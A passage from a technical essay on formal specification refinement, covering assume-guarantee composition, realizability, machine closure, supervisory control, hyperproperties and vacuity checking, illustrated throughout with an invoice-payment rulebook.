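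The induction needs a first step at which something goes wrong, and only a violation of a safety property has one. Suppose the payment part must eventually pay if the logging part eventually logs, and the logging part must eventually log if the payment part eventually pays. Both can stay idle forever without either violating its requirement at any particular moment.

Composing contracts with the formula avoids this mistake. When each part assumes the other's guarantee, the composition still permits both guarantees to fail together, as in the circle of contracts in the previous section. Ruling this out requires the induction on time.

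Abadi and Lamport proved a general version in 1993. Suppose part 1 guarantees M1 assuming E1, and part 2 guarantees M2 assuming E2. Let E be an assumption about the environment of the whole system, and write M̄ for the smallest safety property that contains M. The theorem states that the composed system guarantees M1 ∩ M2 assuming E if

E ∩ M̄1 ∩ M̄2 ⊆ E1 ∩ E2

and the following conditions hold:

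- E, E1 and E2 are safety properties and, apart from the starting state, each restricts only the environment it describes.
- M̄1 and M̄2 each restrict only the steps of their own part.
- No step belongs to both parts.

The theorem applies to the *realizable part* of each specification, which contains only the behaviours that some system satisfying the specification could produce. M1 and M2 may include liveness properties, but the proof that the assumptions hold can use only the safety properties M̄1 and M̄2.

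The 1993 paper writes a contract as "if E holds then M holds", which caused the previous section's problem with endless runs, where a later outage could excuse an earlier payment. In 1995, Abadi and Lamport required M to hold at least one step longer than E. Under the 1995 version, a system that pays an invoice of 900 while the ledger is up breaks its contract immediately, whatever happens to the ledger later. They point out that both versions allow the same implementations, because no system can foresee what its environment will do. The 1995 version permits fewer behaviours, so adopting it is a tightening.

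The 1995 paper also covers revisions that are not tightenings on their own but are harmless in the system where they occur. In its example, two processes calculate the greatest common divisor of a and b. The first subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the second subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. A revision makes the first process copy b in one step and subtract the copy in a later one. If b changed between those steps, the process would subtract an outdated value, which the old version could not do. But the second process never changes b while a is larger, so b can't change between the steps in the combined system.

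To justify such a revision, the *Decomposition Theorem* uses an assumption Ei about the surroundings of each part i. Let Vi be the part's old version and Vi′ its new one. All the new versions together refine all the old ones if, for every part i,

- V̄1 ∩ … ∩ V̄n ⊆ Ei
- Ei ∩ Vi′ ⊆ Vi
- (Ēi)₊ᵥ ∩ V̄i′ ⊆ V̄i

The first condition requires the safety parts of the old versions to ensure every assumption. The second requires each new version to refine the old one when its assumption holds. In the third, v is a list of variables, and (Ēi)₊ᵥ contains the behaviours in Ēi and those that satisfy Ēi up to some point, take one more step and then never change v again. The new version must therefore keep the old version's safety requirements for at least one step after its assumption fails.

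Without the third condition, the theorem would be false. We could then choose Ei = Vi for safety properties, which makes the first two conditions trivially true, and "prove" that any new versions refine any old ones. The first condition also means that in practice the assumptions have to be safety properties.

Some circular arguments about liveness are valid if they refer to earlier times. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) gives a rule for proving that every property in a set P holds at all times. For each p in P, one proves that p holds at time t if certain properties in P held at all times up to t − 1 and some of those also hold at t. The properties assumed at t must come before p in a fixed order with no infinite descending chains. The properties assumed only up to t − 1 can be any in P, including p itself. If P is finite, every circle of dependencies must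 therefore include at least one property assumed only up to t − 1. Every statement in a circle must also have the form "always p", although p may be a property that something eventually happens.

In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) checked the soundness of a proof rule by McMillan with the PVS proof assistant. McMillan applied the rule to a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction can't finish until its inputs arrive, and some inputs are results of other instructions. The instruction that produces a result always enters the processor before the one that needs it, so the proof can assume that earlier instructions finish. The method reduced the problem to five model-checking tasks, which took 3.2 seconds in total on a 233 MHz computer. The result covers any number of registers, waiting instructions and execution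 units.

The company could repair its idle system in the same way. The payment part would have to eventually pay the first invoice, and eventually pay each later invoice if the logging part has logged the previous one. The logging part would have to eventually log each invoice once the payment part has paid it. Induction on the invoices then proves that the system pays and logs all of them.

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) shows that no sound circular assume-guarantee rule can cover every valid case and still examine the parts separately. Each rule has premises, a conclusion and a side condition. A rule is *sound* if the conclusion holds whenever the premises and side condition do. It is *complete* if the side condition holds whenever the premises and conclusion do, so that it never excludes a valid case. It is *compositional* if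 no premise concerns both systems together and the side condition is a logical combination of conditions that each concern at most one system.

Maier proves that no circular rule has all three qualities if the specifications include an infinite *fork*. This is an infinite collection in which any two different members have the same intersection, and that intersection is also in the collection. If there are at least two possible events, such forks exist both among arbitrary sets of infinite behaviours and among safety properties. A revision may therefore still be safe when a reviewer can't justify it with a sound circular rule, and the reviewer may have to examine the parts together.

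Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, do give a sound and complete circular rule, but by "complete" they mean only that every true conclusion has some proof, which may use additional statements about the system. Maier points out that finding those statements can make the search for a proof harder.

### Tightenings that block each other

Two valid tightenings can also together stop a system from doing anything useful. Suppose the record shows payment and logging as separate events, each happening at most once per invoice. Both parts' original specifications allow either order. The payment team then decides to pay only after a log entry, so no payment can go unrecorded. The logging team decides to log only after a payment, so the log never lists a payment that didn't happen.

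| Specification | Permitted sequences for one invoice | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing; pay; log; pay then log; log then pay | 5 |
| Pay only after logging | nothing; log; log then pay | 3 |
| Log only after paying | nothing; pay; pay then log | 3 |
| Both revisions | nothing | 1 |

Each revision alone still allows the system to both pay and log an invoice, so neither team would find a problem by examining its own change. When both revisions are in force, each part waits for the other and the system is in *deadlock*. The result still refines the original, and every safety proof about the original still holds. If the specification also required every invoice to be paid eventually, no behaviour in which an invoice arrives would satisfy it.

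Independent implementability doesn't prevent the deadlock, because the two contracts can remain compatible despite it. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, warns that if interfaces leave too much open, teams can build components that meet their specifications but can't interact. Here the original specifications didn't say whether payment or logging came first, and the teams made opposite choices. The company could have prevented this by fixing the order before the teams started work. It could also check after each merge that the combined system can still pay an invoice, because checking each part separately can't establish this.

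### Rules that don't combine by intersection

The proofs in this section rely on combining specifications by intersection or by the contract formula. Many rulebooks combine their rules in other ways, and adding a prohibition can then make the rulebook as a whole less strict.

Exceptions are one reason a revision that only adds a prohibition can loosen a specification. Suppose V4 and V5 both include the clause "If the other rules leave no permitted answer, ask a human." Under V4 the clause never applies, because the system can always refuse. V5 forbids refusing an invoice of 900, so the clause now applies and the system may ask a human about that invoice, which V4 forbade. The clause may well be a good idea, but a reviewer has to include its effects when comparing the versions.

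Priorities can have the same effect. Many firewalls use *first-match ordering*, in which the first rule that applies to a request decides it and later rules have no effect. Suppose the company's list is

1. For invoices of 900, refuse.
2. For all other invoices, give any answer.

Adding a rule at the top of a list can loosen the list. Suppose the new rule is "For invoices from new suppliers, ask or refuse." It restricts what the system may do with new suppliers' invoices of 100 and 400. But a new supplier's invoice of 900 now matches this rule first, so the system may ask a human where it previously had to refuse. Changing the order of existing rules can also loosen a list.

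Access policies often use a safer method in which denials override permissions, as in Cedar. If P1, …, Pm are the sets of requests that the permissions cover and F1, …, Fn are the sets that the prohibitions cover, the policy permits

(P1 ∪ … ∪ Pm) ∩ ¬F1 ∩ … ∩ ¬Fn

Adding a prohibition to a Cedar policy intersects this set with another one, so it can never loosen the policy. Adding a permission enlarges the set unless existing rules already permit or forbid every request the new permission covers, in which case the set stays the same. A reviewer therefore has to compare the complete policies before approving a new permission.

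Two edits that are harmless separately can loosen a policy when combined. Suppose a policy permits paying invoices of 100 and 400 and forbids paying invoices of 900. One author adds permission to pay any invoice, which changes nothing because the prohibition still blocks payments of 900. Another author, also working from the original, deletes the prohibition as redundant because no existing permission covers those payments. Each edit passes the tightening check against the original policy, but merging the texts lets the system pay invoices of 900. Intersecting the two edited policies would keep the ban, and comparing the merged text with the original would reveal the loosening.

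## Testing whether the tightened specification can still be met

No system could satisfy V5, even though it passes every comparison with its predecessor. The feasibility condition detects this problem in specifications that cover one operation at a time, but specifications of endless runs need further tests.

### Promises survive, but ways of keeping them may not

Refinement preserves liveness when the comparison covers complete behaviours. If V1 also requires infinitely many payments, so does every version that refines it. The common claim that refinement loses liveness is true only when the comparison is between finite traces.

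Now suppose the company adds V3's ban on all payment. The new version is a valid tightening and still contains the promise, but no behaviour can satisfy both the promise, which requires infinitely many payments, and the ban, which allows none. The promise holds for every permitted behaviour only because there are no permitted behaviours.

An impossible specification also provides no protection, because the proof that later versions inherit old guarantees applies only to systems that satisfy the latest version. Impossible specifications occur in practice with *shields*, components that override a learning agent's action when it would violate a safety specification. According to Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, shield specifications are commonly impossible to enforce because their requirements contradict each other.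 The shield then no longer guarantees safety.

### Satisfiability

A specification is *satisfiable* if it permits at least one behaviour. Programs can decide this for specifications in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a notation for requirements on infinite sequences with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a tool that translates ordinary language into LTL and uses such a program to check the result. If the specification is satisfiable, the program returns an infinite sequence that satisfies it. If not, it returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the requirements that cannot all be met together. For V3 with the promise of infinitely many payments, the core would contain the promise and the ban on all payment, so the author would know which two rules to reconcile.

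The test is weak because one acceptable run is enough to pass it, however unlikely that run is.

### Machine closure

Suppose the company starts from V0 and adds a safety property S, "after any refusal, the system pays nothing", and a liveness property L, "the system pays infinitely many invoices". A system that pays every invoice satisfies both, so the specification is satisfiable. But S also allows the system to refuse the first invoice, and after that no continuation satisfies both S and L. A clerk who checked each answer only against the safety properties could therefore obey all of them and still make L impossible to satisfy.

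The pair (S, L) is *machine closed*, a term introduced earlier for comparing state machines, if every finite trace that S allows is the beginning of some behaviour in both S and L:

pref(S) ⊆ pref(S ∩ L)

*Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* shows that when finite automata define the properties, a program can decide whether the tightened specification can still be met. *Machine Closure* (2020) depicts the traces that fail this test as a region of dead ends, which a system can enter by taking only permitted steps.

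The company can repair its specification by replacing S with "never refuse". This permits the same behaviours as before, because S and L together already ruled out refusals. L requires infinitely many payments, so a payment would follow any refusal, and S forbids that. The revision therefore counts as a tightening, and the new pair is machine closed. Any satisfiable specification can be repaired in the same way, by replacing S with the smallest safety property that contains S ∩ L, as in Alpern and Schneider's decomposition. Two specifications that permit the same behaviours can thus differ in whether they are machine closed, depending on how the author divides them into prohibitions and promises.

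Another common repair rewrites liveness as a *fairness condition*, such as "if the rules permit payment continuously from some point on, the system pays infinitely often", but this loosens the specification. Such a condition keeps the specification machine closed if it applies to steps that S already permits. But S never permits payment again after one refusal, so the system then meets the condition without doing anything more. The new version therefore lets the system refuse every invoice forever, which the old one forbade.

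Computer scientists have disagreed about whether to insist on machine closure. Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber argued in 1990 against writing specifications without it. In *Preserving Liveness* (1991), Abadi, Alpern and colleagues replied that most reasonable specifications are machine closed, but that requiring it everywhere is neither desirable nor possible. They cite Lamport's specification of how a database should handle simultaneous transactions, which is simple because it isn't machine closed. They also point out that routine steps in refinement proofs, such as adding prophecy variables, can destroy machine closure.

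*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017) advises never using a non-machine-closed specification to describe how a system works, though in extremely rare cases one may be the best description of what a system should do. People and software consult a rulebook before each action, so its use is closer to describing how a system works. It therefore seems reasonable for a tightening-only rule to require machine closure.

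### Realizability

Suppose the company instead combines V3 with the promise "if invoices of 100 keep arriving for ever, the system pays at least one of them". The combined specification is satisfiable and machine closed, because any finite trace that V3 allows can continue with an endless series of invoices for 400, all refused, and the promise then holds without any payment. But that continuation requires suppliers to stop sending invoices of 100, which the system can't make them do.

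To rule out such cases, we treat the specification as a game between the system and its environment. A *strategy* f for the system chooses each answer from the amounts that have arrived so far. The specification V is *realizable* if there is a strategy f such that, for every infinite sequence of amounts a1, a2, a3, …, the behaviour

(a1, f(a1)), (a2, f(a1, a2)), (a3, f(a1, a2, a3)), …

is in V. Satisfiability requires only one sequence of amounts with suitable answers, while realizability requires one strategy that works for all of them.

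Researchers initially overlooked this difference. Pnueli recalls in the lecture slides *Synthesis of Designs* (2006) that around 1981 Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson each concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable. Programs built on that basis are acceptable only if the environment fully cooperates. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues write in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (2016) that several groups proposed the game in the late 1980s and that one of them introduced the word "realizable".

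V5 is also satisfiable and machine closed but unrealizable, since a single invoice of 900 defeats every strategy. The feasibility condition already catches this, but some conflicts appear only across rounds. Rodríguez and colleagues give an example in which the environment chooses an integer x in each round and the system replies with an integer y, under two rules:

- If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
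- If x is at least 2, y must be less than x in the same round.

The environment can win by playing 1 and then 2, because the second y would have to be an integer strictly between 1 and 2, and there is none. A search over two rounds finds these moves, but a search limited to one round finds no problem. Such a short list of moves is also a good explanation to give the author of a faulty revision, because anyone can check it by hand.

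A simple procedure decides whether a safety specification with finitely many states is realizable. It deletes every state where, for some input, no permitted answer leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The specification is realizable exactly when the starting state remains. The example needs two states, one in which y is free and one in which y must exceed 1. The procedure deletes the second state because the system has no permitted answer to x = 2 there. It then deletes the first because x = 1 always leads to the second.

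The table compares the specifications in this section.

| Specification | Satisfiable | Machine closed | Realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, and infinitely many payments | no | no | no |
| No payment after a refusal, and infinitely many payments | yes | no | yes |
| V3, and one payment if invoices of 100 keep arriving | yes | yes | no |
| V5 | yes | yes | no |
| V4 | yes | yes | yes |

The second row shows that a realizable specification need not be machine closed, so a reviewer needs both tests. A system that pays every invoice satisfies it, but a system that obeys only the prohibitions can reach a state from which it can no longer satisfy the specification.

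A stricter test combines these two tests by requiring the system to have a winning strategy from every finite trace that the prohibitions allow. Suppose V1 also forbids payment after a refusal, and requires the system to pay infinitely many invoices of 100 if they keep arriving. A system can satisfy this by paying every invoice of 100 and asking about the rest. The specification is also machine closed, because invoices of 100 might stop arriving after a refusal. But it fails the combined test, because a system that has refused an invoice can no longer pay any, and it can't stop its suppliers from sending more invoices of 100.

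### The cost of deciding realizability

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that, for LTL, the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, according to the handbook chapter *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*. Every algorithm for it therefore takes doubly exponential time on some specifications. If the running time is 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, adding one symbol squares it. The chapter says the result discouraged researchers for decades.

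Restricting the form of the specification makes the problem much easier. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, study a fragment called GR(1), whose promises have the form

(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn)

where GF p means that p is true infinitely often. If the environment makes every p true infinitely often, the system must do the same for every q. Prohibitions go into the rules for permitted steps. Deciding realizability then takes on the order of mnN² symbolic steps, where N is the number of states and each symbolic step handles a whole set of states at once.

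The company's promise about invoices of 100 fits this form with m = n = 1. Here p1 means that an invoice of 100 has just arrived, and q1 is a flag that turns on when the system first pays such an invoice and stays on afterward. Real specifications can be harder to handle because N may grow exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states. Still, Bloem and colleagues used the method on two small but realistic hardware designs, one of them a controller that decides which device may use a shared data bus.

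A test for full LTL that needs less computation is *strong satisfiability*, which checks whether every sequence of inputs has a suitable sequence of answers, even if choosing those answers requires seeing the inputs in advance. It would catch both V5 and the broken promise about invoices of 100. It would miss "Pay the first invoice if an invoice of 900 ever arrives later, and otherwise refuse it", because a right answer always exists but depends on invoices that haven't arrived yet.

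Language models have recently outperformed the specialised tools. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 1,586 problems of the 2025 competition for such tools. For each problem, the model had to produce either a circuit that satisfies the specification or a strategy with which the environment defeats every circuit. A model checker tested each answer and returned a counterexample if it was wrong. The two leading tools solved 1,295 and 1,297 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 on its first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections.

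This works even if the model's reasoning is unreliable, because the model checker verifies the answer. A reviewer can likewise ask whoever proposes a revision to supply a system that satisfies it, then check that system. Checking a given system is usually much easier than finding one, and the company's current system may already satisfy the revision.

### Impossibility is permanent

An unrealizable specification stays unrealizable under every tightening. Let V′ refine V, and suppose a strategy f realizes V′. Then the resulting behaviour is in V′ whatever invoices arrive. Since V′ ⊆ V, that behaviour is also in V, so f realizes V too. Therefore, if V is unrealizable, so is V′.

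An unsatisfiable specification stays unsatisfiable when it is tightened, because the only subset of an empty set is the empty set. A contract that cannot be met still cannot be met after tightening, since tightening never reduces the set of environments in which the system has to succeed.

The test therefore has to come before adoption. The company can freely reject a draft of V5, but once V5 is in force, any version that some system could satisfy would loosen it, which the tightening-only rule forbids. If several revisions take effect together, the reviewer has to test the merged version, because a system may be able to satisfy each revision alone but not all of them at once.

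Tightening an unrealizable specification can't make it realizable, which makes an old mistake easier to find. If the latest version in a chain is unrealizable, the reviewer can test the middle version to learn which half contains the revision that caused the problem, then repeat this within that half. A chain of 1,000 revisions needs about ten tests.

Tightening a specification further can restore machine closure. Banning refusals did this for the company's specification, because the system could still meet its liveness requirement if it avoided the dead ends.

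### Controllers that can only forbid

*Supervisory control theory* deals with a similar problem in factories and other automated equipment. It starts with a *plant*, a machine restricted only by its physical limits, and adds a *supervisor* that disables some events. The supervisor can't force the plant to do anything, and it can't disable *uncontrollable* events, such as a customer pressing a button.

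Designing a supervisor for safety alone would be trivial because, as Ehlers and colleagues point out, a supervisor that disables everything it can is safe whenever a safe supervisor exists. But it may stop the plant halfway through a task. The theory therefore also requires a supervisor to be *non-blocking*, which means that every finite trace can continue to a *marked* state, one in which the plant has completed its task.

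If any safe and non-blocking supervisor exists, there is a unique most permissive one, which allows every behaviour that the others allow. Adding a rule can only shrink the set of behaviours it allows or leave that set unchanged, because any supervisor that is safe and non-blocking under the new rules is also safe and non-blocking under the old ones.

In the invoice example, invoice arrivals are uncontrollable, answers are controllable, and the marked state is when no invoice is waiting. The most permissive supervisor allows 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3 pairs under V0 to V4 respectively. V5 still permits two pairs, but no non-blocking supervisor exists because an invoice of 900 can arrive and V5 permits no answer to it.

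A rule can also restrict actions that it doesn't mention. Ehlers and colleagues describe a coffee machine with two recipes. One has one grinding step and two brewing steps, and the other has two grinding steps and three brewing steps. If a new rule limits brewing to two steps, the supervisor must also forbid a second grinding step, because the machine could never finish a cup after it. If the limit falls to one brewing step, neither recipe can finish. The supervisor can't stop a customer from pressing the button, so no non-blocking supervisor exists.

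Non-blocking keeps completion possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the path to completion may depend on uncontrollable events and the plant may never take it. A specification that does guarantee progress may have no most permissive controller. For example, a system that must eventually pay may wait any finite number of rounds first, but a controller that allowed every finite delay would also allow the system to wait forever.

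### When no permitted action is left

In the game that Bloem and colleagues use, a system with no permitted answer loses, and play stops. A company keeps operating when an invoice of 900 arrives under V5, but the invoice stays in the queue, its due date passes, and the supplier may send a reminder or sue.

Under V5, anything the system does with an invoice of 900 breaks a rule. Paying it breaks the ban added in V1, asking a human breaks the one added in V4, and refusing breaks the one added in V5. Leaving it unanswered breaks the requirement, in force since V0, that every round has an answer. V4 made the system refuse these invoices, so if it leaves one unanswered under V5, the change has led to new behaviour that V4 forbade, even though V5 is a valid tightening.

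The specification doesn't determine which rule the system breaks. That may depend on a default setting in the software or on an employee who wants to clear the queue. If the default is to pay, adopting the strictest version brings back the payments that the first revision banned.

To prevent this, the company can name a *fallback action* in V0 and require every revision to permit it after every finite trace, whatever invoice arrives next. A system that always takes the fallback then produces only permitted finite traces. That is enough to satisfy a safety property, so a revision that is a safety property is guaranteed to be realizable.

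The choice of fallback determines which revisions the company has to reject. If the fallback is to refuse, V1 to V4 are acceptable and V5 isn't. If it is to ask a human, the company has to stop at V3, because V4 forbids asking.

The system must be able to carry out the fallback by itself at any time. Sending a question to a human meets this condition, but receiving a reply doesn't. Doing nothing can be harmful, since an unanswered invoice may incur late fees. The company has to choose the fallback early, because permitting an action that the current version forbids is a loosening. Even with a fallback, the system may be unable to keep its promises. V3 always permits refusal, but it is still unrealizable with the promise about invoices of 100.

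Event-B, a method for developing systems by refinement, handles the problem with an additional proof. Each event in an Event-B model has a *guard*, a condition that must be true for the event to occur, and a refinement may strengthen the guards. Let G1, …, Gn be the old guards and H1, …, Hm the new ones. To show that a refinement introduces no new deadlock, developers can prove that in every reachable state

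G1 ∨ … ∨ Gn ⇒ H1 ∨ … ∨ Hm

The formula means that if some event could occur before the revision, some event can still occur after it. The change from V4 to V5 fails this test when an invoice of 900 is waiting. In an invoice system, the formula should include only the system's own actions. If new invoices can always arrive, counting their arrival would make the right-hand side true even when the system is stuck. The proof assumes that the old version had no deadlock, so the first version needs a separate check.

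Event-B also has an obligation for new internal events, such as consulting a fraud list before each answer. Developers can meet it by showing that each of these events reduces a quantity that can't decrease forever. Without this obligation, a comparison that ignores stuttering might accept a system that keeps consulting the list and never answers.

### Requirements on the whole set of behaviours

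Refinement also fails to preserve some hyperproperties, which are requirements on a whole set of behaviours. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of behaviours, which a system satisfies when its own set of behaviours is a member. They show that refinement preserves exactly the *subset-closed* hyperproperties, those for which every subset of a member is also a member.

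The requirement "it remains possible to pay somebody" is not subset-closed, because a set of behaviours that meets it no longer does once every behaviour with a payment is removed. A limit on the average response time over all runs is not subset-closed either. For example, a system whose two runs have response times of 0.5 and 1.4 seconds averages 0.95 seconds, which meets a limit of one second. Removing the faster run raises the average to 1.4 seconds, which exceeds the limit even though no response has become slower.

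In the first section, tightened rules revealed which suppliers were under investigation. This confidentiality failure is an example of the *refinement paradox*, which computer scientists associate with Jeremy Jacob's work in the late 1980s. A correct implementation of a provably secure design can still reveal the secret. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, the original system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so a system that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement.

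Whether a confidentiality requirement still holds after tightening depends on its exact definition. *Generalized noninterference* requires that for any two runs, the system also has a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the publicly visible events of the other. Tightening can break this requirement by removing the third run. *Observational determinism* requires that any two runs that look the same to the public at the start keep looking the same. Tightening preserves this requirement because a violation always consists of a pair of runs, and removing runs never creates a new pair.

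The company could therefore protect suppliers under investigation with the rule "Whenever the same invoices arrive, give the same answers, whoever is under investigation." A version of the specification that lets the system either pay or ask breaks this rule, because it allows different answers to the same invoices. If a version satisfies the rule, every tightening of it does too.

The disadvantage is that the system can have no visible free choices, even ones unrelated to the secret. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons to permit such choices: the order in which a computer runs its tasks may vary harmlessly, and a modeler may not know the probabilities involved. A company that allows them has to recheck confidentiality after every revision. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys algorithms for checking such requirements.

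## Testing whether requirements still have content

Even a realizable specification can contain requirements that no longer constrain the system. Suppose the invoice rules have included "Whenever the system asks a human, it later records the decision" since V0, so that auditors can see who approved what. V4 forbids the system from asking humans anything, so every behaviour V4 permits satisfies this requirement. The requirement has become *vacuous*, meaning that behaviours satisfy it only because the situation it covers never arises.

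V4 passes all the earlier tests. It refines V3, some system can satisfy it, and any proof about recorded decisions remains correct. But the requirement was useful only because humans made decisions that an auditor could check, and humans make no such decisions under V4.

### The definition and the test

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM defined vacuity for model checking in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001). A part ψ of a formula φ *affects* φ in a system M if replacing ψ with some other formula changes whether M satisfies φ. M satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and some part of φ does not affect φ in M.

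In LTL, the requirement about decisions is

G(ask → F record)

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Under V4 we could replace "record" with any other formula and the requirement would still hold, so "record" does not affect it.

Nobody can try every replacement. According to Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Beer and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of formulas, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the idea to more expressive notations. In *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (2003), Kupferman and Vardi showed that if ψ occurs only once in φ, a single replacement is enough. The test has four steps:

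1. Check that M satisfies φ.
2. Replace ψ with "false" if making ψ true more often could only help to satisfy φ, or with "true" if it could only hurt. Call the result φ′.
3. Check φ′. If M satisfies it, M satisfies φ vacuously.
4. If M does not satisfy φ′, the model checker returns a behaviour that satisfies φ but not φ′. This behaviour is an *interesting witness*, an example in which ψ makes a difference.

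One replacement is enough because φ′ is the hardest version to satisfy. It implies every other formula we could get by replacing ψ.

In the example, replacing "record" with "false" gives a formula that is true only if the system never asks. V3 permits behaviours that violate this formula. In one witness, the system asks a human about an invoice of 400, records the decision and then refuses everything. The formula holds under V4, so the requirement is vacuous under V4. Replacing "ask" with "true" instead gives "the system records decisions infinitely often", which fails under both versions.

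The test needs only one more model-checking run for each part of the formula. It gets harder when the same part occurs several times, because some occurrences may help to satisfy the formula while others make it harder to satisfy. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, cites a proof that the problem is then co-NP-complete for the logic CTL, so a method that is fast on every formula is unlikely to exist.

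Beer and colleagues reported that 20 per cent of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its environment or the formula. The figure summarises IBM's experience with chips in the 1990s, so it can't be used to predict the rate in a modern rulebook, but it does show that specialists often wrote requirements that held for the wrong reason. Vacuity checking has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents.

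Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and could be strengthened without failing. If a requirement φ is vacuous in this sense, every behaviour the current version permits also satisfies a stronger formula φ′, which refines φ. Any later tightening permits only some of those behaviours, so φ′ still holds and φ stays vacuous.

### Vacuous rules and redundant rules

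A reviewer can run the test on a rulebook alone by letting M contain every behaviour the rulebook permits. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops this idea for specifications that have no system yet. It calls a specification inherently vacuous if it can be simplified without changing the behaviours it permits, and proves that a specification is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously.

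Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that such cases are common even in the GR(1) specifications that researchers use as benchmarks. Their tool also computes a *vacuity core*, which shows where the vacuity comes from. For the requirement about recorded decisions, a core would point to V4's ban on asking.

Beer and colleagues' general definition also counts a rule as vacuously satisfied when it is merely redundant. V1 forbids paying invoices of 900, and V3 forbids all payment. Under V3, V1's ban still holds if we replace "the amount is 900" with "true", so V3 satisfies it vacuously. But invoices of 900 still arrive and the system still may not pay them, so V3 only makes a separate rule for them unnecessary.

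Ben-David, Copty and colleagues report in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, and that studies show users don't regard every vacuity found in practice as a problem. The paper concentrates on *temporal antecedent failure*, where the situation that would trigger a requirement never occurs. This narrower test suits a rulebook better. For a requirement of the form "whenever p happens, q must follow", the reviewer only needs to check whether the new version permits at least one behaviour in which p happens. The satisfiability programs from the previous section can do this.

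### Assumptions that the system makes false

A contract can lose its content in a similar way, because its guarantee applies only when its assumption holds. Suppose the invoice rules include the contract "If invoices of 100 keep arriving and a clerk keeps answering questions, the system keeps paying invoices", where "keep" means infinitely often. Under V2, a system can satisfy this by paying every invoice of 100. V3 forbids all payment, but a system can still satisfy the contract by never asking the clerk anything. The clerk then has no questions to answer, so the assumption is false and the contract requires no payments. V3 with this contract is therefore both realizable and machine closed.

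*Synthesis* tools, which build systems automatically from specifications, often produce solutions like this. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that shares a small maze with a moving obstacle. The robot has to visit two opposite corners infinitely often, assuming that the obstacle visits the other two infinitely often. Both have to pass through the same two middle cells. A good strategy is to wait until the obstacle has moved out of the way, cross, and later return the same way. The tool slugs instead produced a robot that moves into one of the obstacle's corners, or into the middle passage, and stays there for ever. The robot never completes its own task, but it satisfies the specification because the obstacle can't complete its task either.

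Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of his players gets injured, and then injures one himself. They propose that a system should meet four goals:

- *Be Correct*: fulfil the guarantees whenever the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- *Don't be Lazy*: fulfil the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
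- *Never Give Up*: if the guarantees are impossible in the worst case, still try to fulfil them when the environment allows it.
- *Cooperate*: where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

Ordinary synthesis ensures only the first. Bloem and colleagues surveyed the available remedies and found that each fell short of at least one goal.

One partial remedy is the stricter reading of "assumption implies guarantee" used in GR(1) synthesis, which requires the system to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. In one of the paper's examples, the system must grant every request in the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. Under the ordinary reading, the system can refuse all grants, because the environment must then either stop making requests or repeat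 one, and both break the assumption. The stricter reading rules this out because the system breaks its guarantee first. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, it doesn't break the guarantee at any particular moment, so it can again refuse all grants, which is another reason for rule writers to attach deadlines to promises.

Majumdar and colleagues add a condition called *non-conflictingness*. Let B be the system's behaviours and A the behaviours that satisfy the environment's liveness assumptions. The condition is

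pref(B) = pref(B ∩ A)

The environment must still be able to fulfil its assumptions from every point the system can reach. This condition has the same form as machine closure, with the system's behaviours in place of the prohibitions and the environment's assumptions in place of the promises. The paper's algorithm finds a system that satisfies both the specification and this condition, or shows that none exists, and its running time grows at the same rate as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. Under V3 with the clerk's contract, no system could satisfy both, because if the clerk could keep answering questions while invoices of 100 kept arriving, the system would have to pay, which V3 forbids.

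Tightening can destroy non-conflictingness. Majumdar and colleagues give an example in which the environment can always reach its goal, although one permitted run cycles forever through three other states. Keeping only that run leaves a subset of the original behaviours, but the environment can no longer reach its goal. A reviewer who relies on non-conflictingness therefore has to check it again after each revision.

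A condition on the assumption alone avoids this problem. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the environment be able to make the assumption true whatever the system does. A program can test this by deciding realizability with the roles of system and environment swapped. Bloem and colleagues consider a similar condition rather strong, since it excludes assumptions that depend on reasonable cooperation. But the 2008 condition suits a tightening-only rule because a tightening can only weaken an assumption. An environment that can ensure an assumption can also ensure any weaker one, so one check covers all later tightenings of the contract.

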